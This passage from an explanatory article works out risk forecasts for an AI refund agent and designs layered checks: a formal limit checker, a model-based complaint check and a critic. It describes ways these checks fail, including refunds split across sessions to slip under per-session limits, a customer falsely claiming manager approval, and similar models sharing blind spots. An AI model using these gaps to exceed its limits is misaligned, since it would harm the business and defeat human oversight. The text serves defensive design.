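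Let r(s) be the probability that the agent eventually attempts a violation from situation s. It is 1 once the agent attempts one and 0 once the run has finished safely. For every other situation,

r(s) = Σ P(s, s′) r(s′)

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. A probabilistic model checker solves these equations and tests whether the risk is below a chosen limit.

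Suppose the refund company has 1,000 traces. In 930 of them, the day's total never exceeds $300. In the other 70 it does, and the traces record 100 moves from that situation. In 50 the run finishes, in 30 the agent makes another refund within the $500 limit, and in 20 it tries to go over the limit. So the risk r once the total has passed $300 satisfies

r = 0.2 + 0.3r, which gives r = 0.2/0.7, or about 29%

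At the start of a run, the risk is 0.07 × 0.29, or about 2%. If the company intervenes when the risk reaches 25%, it will let most runs continue but step in once the total passes $300. In Plan A, the second refund brings the total to $370. The company could then ask a manager about the rest of the claim before the agent proposes the $160 refund.

The calculation is exact, but its inputs are estimates. Of the 70 runs that passed $300, 20 ended in an attempted violation, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 19% to 40%. The true risk could therefore be above or below the company's threshold. The model also treats every run above $300 alike, whether the customer has one damaged order or five.

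A new planner may behave differently from the one that produced the traces, and an attacker can make an agent do things that no trace contains. Estimating probabilities only by counting events in the traces gives such events a probability of zero. Forecasts are useful for deciding when to call in a person, but a low predicted risk doesn't establish that the next action is acceptable, so the company still needs a gate.

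There is little evidence so far on how well runtime monitoring works. Dantas and colleagues report that it cut unsafe actions by 65.37% in one study of household agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

### The refund agent with both checks

Google has published an open-source agent for customer returns that works on the assumption that an attacker might manipulate the model. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes safeguards outside the model that verify actions, restrict the code it writes and block dangerous requests. The refund company could arrange its own checks on the same principle:

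1. The planner proposes a refund and names the customer, the order and the amount.
2. A formal checker tests the identity rule and the daily limit. It takes the total from the company's ledger, including payments in progress, and approvals from a record that only managers can change.
3. If those rules pass, another rule asks a model whether the customer reported a problem with this order. The model receives the customer's message and a list of her orders.
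4. A critic with the full trace looks for problems that no rule covers, such as a customer who asked for a replacement instead of a refund.
5. The refund runs only if every check allows it.

The formal checker stops Plan A at the third refund, regardless of the critic's assessment or any message from the customer claiming that a manager has agreed. The checker sends the planner an instruction to request approval, and a manager decides whether to grant it.

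This works only if the checker has the whole day's history. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on earlier events, such as allowing a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up within the past hour. The rules can also add up earlier events, as the refund limit requires, but each rule considers only events from one session. If Plan A's refunds were made in three separate chats with different session IDs, each session's total would be under $500. The company would have to use one session per customer per day or take the total from its ledger.

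The question about the complaint may stop Plan B. A model that reads the customer's complaint about the kettle should answer "no" for the lamp. If it doesn't, the critic may still catch the mismatch. Either could miss it, though, and two similar models may make the same mistake. Both checks will probably fail if a customer falsely reports a broken lamp.

If an employee later discovers a mistaken refund, a model can draft a new rule from the trace. The company can test the draft against its invariants and past runs before a person approves it. For Plan B, the most useful change may still be a form where the customer ticks the damaged order, because the checker can then compare the two orders without using a model.
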